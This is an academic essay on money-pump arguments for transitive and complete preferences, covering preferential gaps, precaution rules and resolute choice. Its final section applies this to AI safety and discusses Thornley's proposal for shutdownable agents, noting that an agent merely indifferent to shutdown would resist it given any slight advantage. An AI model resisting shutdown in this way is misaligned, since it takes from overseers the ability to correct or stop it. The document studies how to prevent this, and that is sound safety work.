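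Mongin's first and milder point is about probability. The argument depends on the strong form of dominance, because each ticket beats the next in only one event. If the agent is certain that this event won't happen, it has no reason to prefer that ticket, and the trader can't settle the matter by announcing the odds. Suppose the coffee drinker is convinced that the wheel never stops on red. She still prefers G₂ to G₃ and G₃ to G₁, but is now indifferent between G₁ and G₂. Mongin calls the result "a well behaved ordering", which seems too generous, because these preferences still violate transitivity. He is right that the strict cycle is gone. But the trader can use another device that she trusts, and the money-pump argument requires only one possible situation in which she has to pay.

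Mongin's main example is a rock climber who doesn't know whether his ability next year will be excellent, fair or mediocre. He is offered tickets for Mont Blanc (4,810 metres), Monte Rosa (4,633 metres) and Gran Paradiso (4,061 metres). He will find all three equally dull if his ability is excellent and equally horrendous if it is mediocre. If it is fair, he will notice only large differences in height, so he will prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso but be indifferent between Monte Rosa and either of them.

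Suppose the climb on each ticket depends on his ability. Two of the three events leave him indifferent whatever the tickets give him, so he has only one strict preference among the tickets, and there is no cycle to exploit.

We could use the coloured wheel instead. Mongin answers that decision theory requires states of the world to include everything the agent is uncertain about. That gives nine states, one for each combination of ability and colour. Since "red" covers three states in which the climber has different preferences, Mongin says we can't attach definite preferences to red.

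This answer fails in his own example, because we can apply dominance to the nine states directly. Let the climb on each ticket depend only on the colour, with Mont Blanc as A, Gran Paradiso as B and Monte Rosa as C. In the six states where the climber's ability is excellent or mediocre, he is indifferent between any two climbs. In the other three, where it is fair, he has the coffee drinker's pattern. G₁ is therefore at least as good as G₂ in all nine states and better in one, when the wheel stops on red and his ability is fair. G₂ dominates G₃ and G₃ dominates G₁ in the same way, each with a different colour. Dominance therefore yields the full cycle, provided the climber thinks that each colour could come up while his ability is fair.

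A climber who preferred the lower peaks when his ability was mediocre would be harder to exploit, but the trader could print tickets that give different climbs only if the climber's ability is fair. The objection applies only to an agent who cares about the result of every device a trader could use, such as someone superstitious about colours, numbers, cards and coins. Mongin concludes that the argument is restricted in scope but "by no means invalid". Its scope is restricted much less than his example of the climber suggests.

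### The gap that remains

Neither repair works if Mr. S. has a gap between A and C. The first requires an indifference that a small loss would break, but a gap may remain after such a loss, so he still can't rank C against A⁻. The second, which uses tickets, fails because one ticket dominates another only if its result is at least as preferred in every event. If the event is green, one of G₁ and G₂ gives C and the other gives A, and he regards neither result as at least as preferred as the other.

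Gustafsson deals with this Mr. S. by using a different pump to argue that rational preferences are complete. That argument doesn't assume transitivity, so the reasoning isn't circular. Now suppose that X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z. The repaired arguments rule out Z ≻ X, and completeness rules out a gap between X and Z. That leaves X ≿ Z, as transitivity requires.

Gustafsson's earlier work shows how much depends on this step. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), he argued that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rationality permits incomplete preferences, but works if rationality requires completeness and permits only indeterminacy. He discusses someone who compares a career as a clarinettist with a career in law and doesn't want to judge either to be at least as preferred as the other. If this person's preferences are incomplete, there is no ranking of the two careers.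 If they are indeterminate, the careers are ranked, but it is unsettled which ranking holds, much as it may be unsettled whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

In the 2022 book, he presents the argument for transitivity as a success. He still holds that it relies on completeness, but he now argues that completeness is rationally required. He also withdraws a claim from 2016 about a choice between keeping A and moving on to a choice between A⁻ and B. He had held that moving on is irrational only if the agent then takes A⁻, but he now denies that the rationality of a choice can depend on what the agent does later. Anyone who thinks that the clarinettist may rationally leave the two careers unranked can accept everything in the 2016 paper and still reject the argument for transitivity.

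### What doesn't depend on completeness

Such a person still has to give up a good deal. The argument against strict cycles never mentions completeness, and Gustafsson extends it to any cycle with at least one strict preference in it. He calls the resulting condition Strong Acyclicity:

If X₁ ≿ X₂ ≿ … ≿ Xₙ, then it is not the case that Xₙ ≻ X₁.

Both repairs also work for longer cycles. With sourings, we replace the indifferences one at a time until every step is strict. With gambles, we use n events and n tickets, and shift each ticket's results one place along from the previous ticket's. The condition rules out the original Mr. S., the Mr. S. who is indifferent between A and C, and the coffee drinker, but it allows a gap between A and C.

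Economists call the condition Suzumura consistency, after Kotaro Suzumura, who introduced it in 1976. Bossert says that it is exactly what an agent needs to avoid a money pump. This is true if a money pump is a chain of swaps in which the agent weakly prefers each new option to the one before, yet prefers the first option to the final one. Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura make the same claim in a 2005 paper. Gustafsson rejects it because he thinks a trader can also exploit agents that satisfy the condition but have gaps, or that violate independence.

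The condition also distinguishes gaps from the other violations. Bossert explains in *Suzumura‐consistent relations* that Suzumura proved it necessary and sufficient for extending an agent's preferences to a complete and transitive ordering. The Mr. S. with a gap can reach such an ordering by adding a preference for A over C, without giving up any preference he has. The coffee drinker has already ranked every pair of cups, so she would have to change her mind about at least one pair to satisfy transitivity.

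## Can an agent with incomplete preferences be made to pay?

Gustafsson needs a money pump that works against agents with preferential gaps, because his case for transitivity relies on completeness. Many decision theorists deny that rationality requires completeness, and *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) names Savage, Aumann, Bewley and Mandler among them. Everyday experience seems to support them, since people often compare two options carefully and prefer neither, and a small inducement to take one doesn't settle the choice.

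### A small improvement that settles nothing

Suppose a student can take up a scholarship to study the clarinet (A) or one to study law (B), and prefers neither to the other. Someone then adds $100 to the clarinet scholarship, which turns it into A⁺. She would rather have A⁺ than A, but she still doesn't prefer it to law. Ronald de Sousa, Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have all used cases of this kind to argue that two options can be unranked without being equal. Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument*:

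1. She doesn't prefer A to B, or B to A.
2. She prefers A⁺ to A.
3. She doesn't prefer A⁺ to B.
4. If she were indifferent between A and B, and preferred A⁺ to A, she would prefer A⁺ to B.
5. So she isn't indifferent between A and B. She has a preferential gap.

If the student has made no mistake in any of this, then rationality does not require completeness.

Step 4 follows from transitivity, much as McClennen's premise about breaking ties with a small loss does. Someone who rejects transitivity can say that the student is indifferent between law and either version of the clarinet scholarship, just as the traveller was indifferent between Austin and either trip to Boston. So the argument strictly shows that her preferences violate either completeness or transitivity, though its defenders expect us to give up completeness first.

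Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, show that this is one of three possible arguments that work by slightly amending an option. They derive the exact rationality conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. They also find that the arguments need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice, and may do so only if the underlying ranking is complete. The student's case suggests why. If she has a gap, her preferences are transitive, and she can choose A⁺ or B without passing over anything she prefers. But if we assume she has ranked every pair, we must say she is indifferent between A⁺ and B, and between B and A, while preferring A⁺ to A. The coffee drinker's preferences have the same pattern, and the pump with three tickets works on it.

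Savage's way of ensuring completeness has the same difficulty. According to *Constructive Decision Theory*, he saw how hard it is to tell indifference from incompleteness and chose to use the relation "is not preferred to". This relation is complete because two options can't each be preferred to the other. But it isn't transitive for the student. A⁺ is not preferred to B, and B is not preferred to A, yet A⁺ is preferred to A.

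A sceptic may say that the student has a ranking but hasn't found it yet. If two mountains look about equally tall, building a small cairn on one won't tell us which is taller, but one may well be. This is a good reply when the question is which career is *better*, but it is less convincing when the question is which one the student prefers. Preferences are dispositions to rank options when one compares them, and the student has compared these options without arriving at a ranking.

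### Judging by two standards

An agent can have a gap in her preferences without being confused. Suppose the student scores each scholarship for fulfilment and for security, and weakly prefers one to another only if it scores at least as high on both. Each $100 she loses takes a point off both scores.

| Option | Fulfilment | Security |
|---|---|---|
| A: clarinet | 10 | 4 |
| A⁻: clarinet, less $100 | 9 | 3 |
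| A⁻⁻: clarinet, less $200 | 8 | 2 |
| B: law | 4 | 10 |
| B⁻: law, less $100 | 3 | 9 |

Her preferences are transitive, because "at least as high on both" is a transitive relation. She always prefers a scholarship to the same scholarship with less money. But she has a gap between every version of the clarinet scholarship and every version of the law scholarship, because the clarinet always ranks higher on fulfilment and law always ranks higher on security. She cares about money, but $100 or $200 isn't enough to settle which career she wants. If a trader can make her pay, the gaps must be the reason, since nothing else is wrong with her preferences.

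### Two trades that she may refuse

Suppose the student starts with the clarinet scholarship. A bursar offers to swap it for the law scholarship at no charge. If she accepts, he will offer to swap it back for $100. She knows about both offers in advance.

She can make each trade without accepting something she likes less than what she gives up, because she doesn't prefer A to B or B to A⁻. If she makes both, she ends up with the clarinet scholarship and $100 less than if she had refused to trade. A student who was indifferent between A and B would avoid this loss, because she would prefer B to A⁻ and so refuse the second trade.

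But the student with the gap need not make either trade. She can keep A, or she can swap it for B and stop. The pump is non-forcing, and Gustafsson points out that this makes it a poor way to exploit anyone. If she stops at B, the bursar has swapped a law scholarship for a clarinet scholarship without collecting anything, and she has not been harmed.

The weakness also affects the argument itself, on which preferences are irrational only if they *force* an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation. The student's preferences have not forced her to do so. A defender of completeness might say that being at risk of paying is bad enough, but that would be a new premise, and plenty of people who run a risk avoid the harm.

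### Which trade was the mistake?

Gustafsson uses the non-forcing pump as a step towards a forcing one. He assumes that a student who makes both trades has done something irrational, and asks which trade was at fault. His answer goes as follows:

1. It is irrational to make both trades, because together they replace A with A⁻.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
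3. The second trade is not irrational. By decision-tree separability, only B and A⁻ matter at that point, and she prefers neither to the other.
4. So if she makes both trades, the first one is irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later. So the first trade is irrational even if she would go on to refuse the second.

The principle in the second step is open to doubt. Many people would say that a year of wasted afternoons can be foolish even though no single afternoon was. Gustafsson answers that we can't choose a whole series at once. If a requirement never forbids a belief, a preference or a choice at any moment, it can't steer anyone away from completing the bad series.

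One could also blame the second trade. Before making it, the student might reason that her first trade was rational, that it was rational only if she was going to keep B, and that she must therefore keep B. Gustafsson rejects this because the chance to keep A is by then a sunk cost. He also thinks the first trade is the one to regret, because in it she gave up something she prefers to what she ended up with.

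The result is a *precaution rule*. Suppose an agent can take X or move on to a choice between X⁻ and Y. If it has a preferential gap between X⁻ and Y and doesn't prefer Y to X, the rule requires it to take X.

Gustafsson also defends a more general form of the rule, though he considers the argument for it slightly less conclusive. Choosing one option over another is irrational if it could rationally lead to something less preferred than a possible result of the other, while the other could not lead to anything less preferred than a possible result of the first. Giving up A is irrational under this rule because the student may end up with A⁻, to which she prefers A, and she doesn't prefer B to A.

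The rule protects the student from the bursar's two trades by telling her to keep A. It doesn't help if the bursar first makes her pick which of two choices she will face later, one between A⁻ and B or one between B⁻ and A. Whichever she picks, she may end up paying for something she could have had for free. But this scheme has the same fault as Cantwell's three pairs, because the bursar may end up giving her a law scholarship in exchange for a clarinet scholarship. To be sure of getting money from her, he needs a longer series of offers, in which the precaution rule helps him.

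### Four offers

The student again starts with the clarinet scholarship. The bursar makes up to four offers for it and stops as soon as she accepts one.

| Node | Offer in exchange for A | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻ | she has the clarinet scholarship, less $100 | she goes on to node 2 |
| 2 | A⁻⁻ | she has the clarinet scholarship, less $200 | she goes on to node 3 |
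| 3 | B | she has the law scholarship | she goes on to node 4 |
| 4 | B⁻ | she has the law scholarship, less $100 | she keeps A |

We can solve this from the end, as with the upfront pump, but we need the precaution rule at two of the nodes.

- At node 4, she chooses between A and B⁻. She has a gap between them, so neither choice is irrational.
- At node 3, she can have B, or move on to a choice between B⁻ and A. She doesn't prefer A to B, so the precaution rule tells her to take B.
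- At node 2, she can have A⁻⁻, or decline and end up with B. She has a gap between these too, so neither choice is irrational.
- At node 1, she can have A⁻, or move on to what is in effect a choice between A⁻⁻ and B. She doesn't prefer B to A⁻, so the rule tells her to take A⁻.

She therefore pays $100 to keep the clarinet scholarship, which she could have kept for free by declining all four offers. Every step that leads to her loss is required, so the pump is forcing.

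Suppose another student were indifferent between the two scholarships, so that deducting any money from one would make her prefer the other. She would keep A at node 4, because she prefers it to B⁻. At node 3, she could take B or decline and keep A. At nodes 1 and 2, she would decline, since she would rather have either scholarship in full than the clarinet scholarship with a deduction. She would therefore pay nothing, and a student who strictly prefers one of the scholarships would also get it without paying.

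This pump isn't BI-terminating, because at node 2 backward induction allows the student to decline, and further choices follow. Gustafsson shows that she still doesn't need to trust herself after a mistake. His proof takes the nodes in stages:

1. Suppose she can reach node 4 without an irrational choice. Then she is still rational at node 3, where the precaution rule forbids her to decline. But she must decline at node 3 to reach node 4, so the supposition is false.
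2. Suppose she can reach node 3 without an irrational choice. Given the first result, declining there would be irrational, so she would take B. At node 1, she can therefore expect to choose between A⁻⁻ and B if she declines, and the precaution rule forbids that. But she must decline at node 1 to reach node 3, so this supposition is false too.
3. Suppose she can reach node 2 without an irrational choice. Given the second result, declining there would be irrational, so she would take A⁻⁻. At node 1, she is then really choosing between A⁻ and A⁻⁻. She prefers A⁻, so declining at node 1 is irrational, and she can't reach node 2 rationally after all.

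She must therefore accept the first offer. If her gaps also remain at every level when prices differ slightly, Gustafsson can add earlier offers to the series until she pays a large sum at the start, as he did with the upfront pump.

### What the bursar needs besides the rule

The four offers require her to have a gap between A⁻⁻ and B, and also between B⁻ and A. A gap must therefore survive a small loss on either side, but the definition of a gap ensures only that it survives one on at least one side. Gustafsson adds the premise that rationality requires gaps to survive a small loss on both sides. He argues that someone who has a gap is perplexed by the comparison, and if the perplexity remains after a small loss on one side, it should also remain after some small loss on the other.

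The student satisfies this premise because she can lose small amounts of money with either scholarship. But if the only way to make the law scholarship worse were to halve it, she might then prefer the clarinet scholarship. A small deduction from the clarinet scholarship, however, would not make her prefer law. It is hard to see what mistake she would be making. The premise is plausible when small losses are possible with either option, but much less plausible as a rule for every pair of options.

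This argument assumes that an agent with a preferential gap between two options can still have that gap after one of them is made slightly worse. The argument against cycles assumes almost the opposite, that an agent will always accept some small loss to get an option it strictly prefers.

The student can't defend her payment by saying that she enjoys trading, because she pays at once and keeps what she has, as in the upfront pump. Gustafsson's argument applies less easily to an agent like the lamp-watcher, which cares only about the colour of a lamp. If it can't rank red against blue, nothing could make either colour slightly worse for it. By his stipulation, we may then treat it as indifferent, so it isn't a counterexample to completeness, but he also hasn't given any reason to criticise it.

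### Why not just decline?

The student can refuse all four of the bursar's offers and keep the clarinet scholarship, or refuse the first two and take the law scholarship. Neither plan costs her anything or ever requires her to take something she likes less than another option then on offer. If she always has such a plan available, it seems odd to say that her preferences force her to pay.

The precaution rule forbids both plans. It forbids the first at node 3, where she would be giving up B for a choice between B⁻ and A, and it forbids both at node 1. If she could rationally decline at node 3, she might end up with A, which she prefers to A⁻. Declining at node 1 would then have an upside, and the general form of the rule would no longer forbid it. So the claim that she has nothing to gain by declining at node 1 depends on the rule already forbidding her to decline at node 3.

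Her case is stronger if she is certain that she would keep A at node 4, perhaps because she has a habit of staying with what she has when she prefers neither option. Then she seems to risk nothing by declining B. Gustafsson considers this kind of certainty and replies that he derives the rule without assuming anything about what the agent expects. He suspects that the objection seems attractive because we slip into thinking that, once she is certain to follow her habit, breaking it would be irrational. That thought conflicts with decision-tree separability, which leaves her free to take either option at the last node.

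This reply is correct about the structure of his argument, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. The derivation begins with the claim that making both trades is irrational for anyone who knows what offers are coming. In the money pumps against cyclic preferences, an agent that knows the offers can work out its own later choices, because its strict preferences settle them. A preferential gap doesn't settle a choice, so the student may know every offer and still not know what she will choose. Suppose she has good reason to be certain that she will stop at B, and then, to her surprise, takes A⁻. She has paid for what she could have kept, but it isn't clear that she knew she would do so when she made the first trade. If she didn't know, neither trade need have been irrational, and the derivation fails at its first step.

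Someone who accepts that step has to reject another. They could deny that a bad series of choices must contain a bad choice. Or they could deny separability and adopt a policy that considers options already turned down, so that the student would never accept A⁻ after giving up A. In a forum discussion, Gustafsson replied to such a proposal that no option still available at the second choice dominates A⁻, so the earlier chance to have A should not concern the agent.

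*There are no coherence theorems*, a forum post critical of the argument for completeness, stresses that money-pump arguments, unlike theorems, depend on substantive assumptions. The post distinguishes the claim that rationality requires agents to satisfy a condition from the claim, common in discussions of AI safety, that sufficiently advanced artificial agents *will* satisfy it. This distinction matters for the forcing pump, because an artificial agent that always refused the bursar's four offers would be irrational by Gustafsson's principles but would never lose any money. To predict that such an agent will come to have complete preferences, one needs a reason to think that it will follow the precaution rule, or that something else will push it to fill the gaps in its preferences.

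The forcing pump is valid, but its premises are less secure than those of the pump against cycles. Anyone who accepts separability and the precaution rule must give up gaps that persist despite small losses on both sides. But the rule is at least as controversial as completeness, and someone who finds the student reasonable could treat the pump as evidence against the rule.

### Gaps and gambles

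Another argument against gaps involves no series of trades. Suppose the student has a third scholarship to consider, for teacher training, which she scores at 6 for fulfilment and 6 for security. She has a gap between this and the clarinet scholarship, which scores 10 and 4, and another between it and the law scholarship, which scores 4 and 10. A fair coin toss between clarinet and law has an average score of 7 on each standard, higher than teacher training's 6. If she judges gambles by average scores, she prefers the toss to teacher training, even though she will end up with clarinet or law and prefers neither to teacher training.

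Perhaps the student shouldn't prefer a gamble unless it can lead to something she prefers. In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears use a similar principle about value, negative dominance, on which one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. They add the principle that a lottery is better if it gives some individuals an unambiguously better prospect and everyone else an equally good one. With some modest further assumptions, these principles rule out many forms of moral and prudential incompleteness. The student could escape her own difficulty by not judging gambles by average scores. But the paper's argument doesn't depend on what an agent will do at the next node, so those who defend gaps against the bursar need a separate answer to it.

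In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody (2019) draws a different conclusion from a similar principle. His *Never Worse Principle* is that if one option never does worse than another, you shouldn't prefer the other. He argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it obeys this principle.

An example shows how the two can conflict. A card drawn at random decides which scholarship the student gets, and she can hold one of three tickets:

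| Ticket | Spades | Hearts | Diamonds | Clubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | clarinet + $200 | clarinet + $200 | law + $200 | law + $200 |
| Y | clarinet + $100 | law + $100 | law + $100 | clarinet + $100 |
| Z | law | law | clarinet | clarinet |

Each ticket gives her an even chance of either scholarship, with different amounts of money. X does better than Y if the card is a spade or a diamond, and she can't rank the results in the other suits. It seems reasonable for her to prefer X to Y, since X offers the same chances with an extra $100. For the same reason, it seems reasonable to prefer Y to Z, which does worse than Y in hearts and clubs. Transitivity then requires her to prefer X to Z. But in every suit, one of these two tickets gives her the clarinet and the other gives her law, and she can't rank those results even with a $200 difference. Z therefore never does worse than X, so the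 Never Worse Principle forbids her to prefer X to Z.

If she follows the principle, she violates transitivity and so risks a money pump. Doody accepts that incomplete preferences, such as her gap between clarinet and law, are already enough to make an agent vulnerable to one, but argues that violating transitivity still makes a difference because the money-pump argument for transitivity is more serious than the one for completeness.

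That comparison seems right for cyclic preferences. The upfront pump uses an agent's strict preferences at every step, whereas the four-offer pump needs the precaution rule to turn gaps into required choices. The comparison is less obviously right for the tickets. The student prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but has a gap between X and Z. This is the one pattern of intransitive preferences that the repaired pumps could not cover without assuming completeness. If she holds X, a trader could still offer her Z for X at no charge, then Y for Z and X for Y at a dollar each. Her strict preferences favour the two trades she pays for, so only the free trade is optional, whereas both of the bursar's trades were optional in the simple pump against gaps. But she can decline the free trade and keep X.

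## Can an agent avoid the loss by keeping to a plan?

The student could have kept her clarinet scholarship without paying by refusing all four of the bursar's offers, and Mr. S. could have kept his professorship the same way by refusing all three of the department head's. It seems that each should decide in advance to refuse, and then do so. The money-pump arguments rule out this solution by assuming decision-tree separability. Under this principle, a decision Mr. S. made this morning matters to his choice this afternoon only if it has changed his options.

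Someone who denies separability holds that the past can matter to a choice in its own right. Machina argued for this with his example of the mother and the coin. She tosses the coin, and Abbie wins. The mother can now give Abbie the treat or toss again, and she has always preferred a toss to simply giving Abbie the treat. If only the future counted, she should toss again, and keep tossing forever. She stops because she has already tossed once. A defender of separability can describe the outcome as "Abbie gets the treat after a fair toss", so that the earlier toss is part of an outcome the mother can still reach. The cases are harder when the agent's past doesn't change the outcome in any way the agent may rationally care about.

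### Mr. S. makes a plan

The best-known alternative to separability is *resolute choice*, which McClennen defended in his 1990 book. A resolute agent keeps to its plan even when it would now choose otherwise without the plan. In Rabinowicz's description, the agent considers all the outcomes it could reach, picks one that is worth choosing out of all of them, and then takes each step that leads there.

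Suppose Mr. S. is a full professor with his usual cyclic preferences and faces the upfront pump. He could end up with the full professorship (A), the same post less $25 (A⁻), the associate professorship (B) or the assistant professorship (C). He rules out A⁻, as Ahmed's self-regulation requires. He settles on A and plans to refuse every offer.

1. The department head offers to leave him alone for $25. Mr. S. expects to keep A if he refuses, so he refuses.
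2. The head offers the associate professorship. Mr. S. still expects to keep A, which he prefers, so he refuses.
3. The head offers the assistant professorship. Mr. S. prefers it to A, but he has a plan, so he refuses.

He keeps his post and his $25. Only the last refusal takes resolve, since the other two follow from his preferences once he is sure he will refuse at the end.

However, Mr. S. keeps his money because he is confident, at the first offer, that he won't break his plan, not because of his last refusal. If he broke the plan and took the assistant professorship, the department head would still get no money, and Mr. S. would have the post he prefers. The naive agent in the simple pump, by contrast, lost money because it broke its plan.

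The method also requires at least one option on the list that the agent can rationally choose. Rabinowicz calls a cycle *benign* if an agent can rationally choose from all the options in it, and *vicious* if the agent can't. An agent with a vicious cycle has no plan it can rationally adopt. McClennen avoids the problem by assuming that a rational choice always exists, but Davidson and his colleagues' main complaint about Mr. S. was that he had none. Resoluteness therefore helps only agents that already have a rational choice.

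We still need to know what happens in Mr. S.'s mind at the last offer. Gustafsson finds six accounts in the literature and rejects them all. The two strongest are that Mr. S. acts against his preference and that his preference has changed.

### Refusing what one prefers

On the *Counter-Preferential Approach*, Mr. S. still prefers the assistant professorship at the last offer but turns it down anyway. Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to choose against one's preference at the moment of choice. The outcomes already include everything Mr. S. cares about, so his preference between them reflects all his reasons, and he has no further reason to turn the offer down.

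A defender can reply that without the plan, Mr. S. would have paid $25 at the start and ended up with A⁻. By keeping to it, he gets A, which he prefers to A⁻. Gustafsson grants that this may be a compelling reason to adopt the plan, but denies that it is a reason to carry out the last step. By then, Mr. S. is choosing between A and C, rather than between A and A⁻, and he prefers C.

The defender's best answer is to compare two professors at the end of the afternoon. One was resolute and has A, while the other respected separability and has A⁻. Both have preferred A to A⁻ throughout. It seems odd to call the second professor the rational one when he has done worse by a standard they both accept.

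This comparison shows that it is useful to be a person who will refuse the last offer, but not that refusing is rational once the offer arrives. Similarly, it can be useful to be a person who carries out threats, even though carrying one out after it has failed may do nobody any good. The comparison also doesn't defend the cyclic preferences themselves, because a third professor, who ranks the posts in the order A, B, C, keeps his post and his money too, and never has to refuse anything he prefers.

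### Changing what one prefers

According to Rabinowicz, McClennen's own view is that adopting a plan influences what the agent later judges worth choosing. By the time the department head offers the assistant professorship, Mr. S. has come to prefer the full professorship, so he refuses the offer without a struggle. Gustafsson calls this the *Revision Approach* and raises three objections to it.

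His first objection is that anyone who escapes a pump by changing his mind gives up the preferences the escape was meant to defend. A defender could answer that the change need only be temporary. Mr. S. might revalue the posts for an afternoon, then return to his old preferences without losing any money. But the argument is about whether his preferences are rational when they would cost him money, and having to suspend them then is poor evidence that they are.

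Gustafsson also objects that the approach changes the decision problem. Mr. S. could refuse the first offer and keep his preferences, or refuse it and revise them. These are different options, so a complete description of the problem should list both. The original pump didn't include the option of revising, so the approach doesn't show how to escape the original pump.

Rabinowicz had considered a similar objection in 2000, that a person who can choose a whole plan and then follow it has been given an extra move at the start. He rejected it because a resolute agent "is not a robot" and must decide again at each offer whether to keep to the plan. His reply seems right about an agent that refuses C while still preferring it. It helps McClennen less, because on his account the important change happens when Mr. S. adopts the plan, and the two ways of refusing the first offer leave Mr. S. with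 different preferences.

Gustafsson's last objection is that revising one's preferences might have a downside. Suppose that Mr. S. would lose a night's sleep if he talked himself out of his view of the assistant professorship, and that he would pay $40 to avoid this. He would then rather give the department head $25, and one such situation is enough for the argument.

### Three other kinds of resolve

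On the *Constraint Approach*, Mr. S. becomes unable to accept the later offers once he has planned to refuse them. Gustafsson thinks this misdescribes planning, since people can break their plans even when they keep them. If Mr. S. took a real step to stop himself, such as leaving the country, that would again be an extra option, which might have a price.

The *Second-Order Approach* leaves Mr. S.'s preferences among the posts unchanged but adds a preference for being steadfast that outweighs them. Gustafsson replies that if this preference is strong enough to decide what Mr. S. does, it is one of his overall preferences, which are the ones that have to be transitive.

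That leads to the *Fine-Grained Approach*, which counts keeping to the plan as part of the outcome. Mr. S. now chooses between "A, having kept to my plan" and "C, having broken it", and he may prefer the first. Gustafsson finds it irrational to care about a plan for its own sake. Any reasons Mr. S. had for making the plan no longer apply by the last offer, and even that morning he would have preferred to take C if the choice came down to A or C.

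This is too strict about people who take pride in finishing what they start. A runner may finish a marathon she stopped enjoying at the tenth mile, mainly because she said she would, and she doesn't seem confused. But if Mr. S. cares more about his resolutions than about the difference between the two posts, he does not prefer C to A in the circumstances of the last offer, and the department head has misjudged him. The approach protects people who care about their resolutions in this way, but not someone who cares only about rank, salary and spare cash.

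### Does rationality apply to one choice at a time?

Rabinowicz accepts that a resolute agent escapes the pump and that resolve is good to have, but he denies that rationality requires it. Self-control over time is an ability that people have in different degrees and can improve by training, and it tends to be stronger over short periods than over long ones. On his view, rationality in action is local, so whether Mr. S. chooses rationally at three o'clock depends on what he believes and values then. If Mr. S. can't control what he will do at four, he should take that into account, but his lack of control isn't a fault in the choice he makes at three.

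In 1995 Rabinowicz proposed a compromise, which he calls *wise choice*. The agent considers only plans it expects to carry out if it adopts them, and picks the best one. Mr. S. refuses to pay at the start if he can trust himself to refuse the assistant professorship, and pays if he knows that he would give in. He may be rational in either case, and the two cases differ only in his self-control.

To support this, Rabinowicz compares a person over time to a family that owns things together but lets each member make decisions alone. Suppose a couple have tickets to Paris. The wife prefers Rome to Paris and Paris to Oslo, and the husband prefers Oslo to Rome. Neither of them has cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz describes a series of three swaps that would exploit the couple, and the upfront pump works on them too:

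1. A travel agent asks the wife for a small fee to leave them with Paris.
2. If she refuses, he offers the husband Oslo instead.
3. If the husband refuses, he offers the wife Rome.

At the last offer the wife would take Rome. The husband foresees this and would take Oslo, which he prefers to Rome. The wife foresees that and pays the fee, because she would rather have Paris at a small cost than Oslo. The couple end up paying for tickets they already had. They could have avoided the fee by deciding together, but it is hard to say that either was individually irrational.

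The comparison works well as a defence of someone who lacks self-control, but less well as a defence of Mr. S.'s preferences. The couple lose money only because they disagree with each other. Mr. S. has the same three preferences at the first offer and at the last, so a conflict between his earlier and later selves can't explain his loss.

### The student remembers what she gave up

To keep to a plan that avoids the loss, Mr. S. has to at some point refuse a post he prefers. The student with the two scholarships can keep to such a plan without acting against any preference, because she has no preference between clarinet and law, and a small loss on either side doesn't give her one.

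The sixth reading of resolute choice, the *Conservative Approach*, fits her case because it has an agent follow its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. This doesn't help Mr. S., who does prefer to depart. But Gustafsson acknowledges that if rationality required the Conservative Approach, his money pump against incomplete preferences would fail.

In his 2023 forum post against coherence theorems, Elliott Thornley proposes a rule that works much the same way without an explicit plan. Under this rule, an agent that has turned down an option never later chooses anything it likes less than that option.

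In the bursar's two-trade scheme, the rule still lets the student swap clarinet (A) for law (B). But she then refuses to pay $100 to swap back, because that would leave her with A⁻, which she likes less than the A she turned down. She studies law and has lost nothing. Since she doesn't prefer A⁻ to B, she also hasn't had to refuse anything she prefers to what she has.

The rule also protects her from a loss in the four-offer scheme, where the bursar offers A⁻, then A⁻⁻ (clarinet less $200), then B, then B⁻ (law less $100).

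- At the last offer, she has turned down B, so she may not take B⁻. She keeps A.
- At the third, she may take B or go on and keep A.
- At the second, she has turned down A⁻, so she may not take A⁻⁻.
- At the first, she can take A⁻, or refuse and end up with A or B.

When the agent's past choices count, Gustafsson's own precaution rule, in its general form, requires her to refuse the first offer and keep her money, since refusing can lead to A and can't lead to anything she likes less than A⁻. The same rule made her pay when her past choices didn't count.

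Thornley argues that his rule will never require an agent to act against a preference if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming. Suppose the rule did require this of an agent that has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because the agent prefers X to Y, so the agent must choose Z, even though it prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, it also prefers X to Z. Everything it could get by turning down X was therefore worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept X.

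The proof fails without transitivity. If Mr. S. follows the rule in the upfront pump, then by the last offer he has turned down the associate professorship. He prefers that job to the assistant professorship, so he must refuse the assistant professorship and keep A, even though he likes A less. The rule does not require the student to act against a preference.

Gustafsson objects that it would not be irrational for the student to break such a rule. Suppose she planned to keep A and has reached the last offer. When she made her plan, she did not prefer A to B⁻. Her only reason not to plan on B⁻ was that she could have had B, and B is no longer available. So it is hard to see why she shouldn't take B⁻ now.

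The objection matters because the defender can stop the pump only by saying that it would be irrational for the student to break the rule. If she may either follow it or break it, she could still rationally end up with B⁻, and the precaution rule forbids her to turn down B. One reason for calling it irrational to break the rule is that doing so would complete a series of choices that both sides regard as irrational. Gustafsson would answer that the fault lies earlier in the series. The student's preferences can't settle the matter, because she has none between A and B⁻. The defender is in a better position here than with Mr. S., since the student gives up nothing she prefers by following the rule, but that doesn't show that she is required to follow it.

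### What follows for artificial agents

Thornley is responding to an argument common in discussions of AI safety. Its first premise is that certain theorems show that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will follow a *dominated strategy*, one that leaves it worse off in some respect and better off in none. Its second premise is that advanced artificial agents will avoid dominated strategies, and it concludes that they will maximise expected utility. Thornley rejects the first premise. Several of the theorems cited don't involve dominated strategies, and one that does involve them assumes that preferences are complete. An artificial agent with gaps in its preferences could avoid dominated strategies by following his rule, whether or not rationality requires it to.

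Thornley also has a practical interest in preferential gaps, which he has proposed using to design an agent that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button. If an agent were merely indifferent between shutting down and carrying on, the slightest advantage in carrying on would give it a reason to resist. A preferential gap can remain even if either option improves slightly. But the proposal would have little appeal if agents with gaps wasted their resources.

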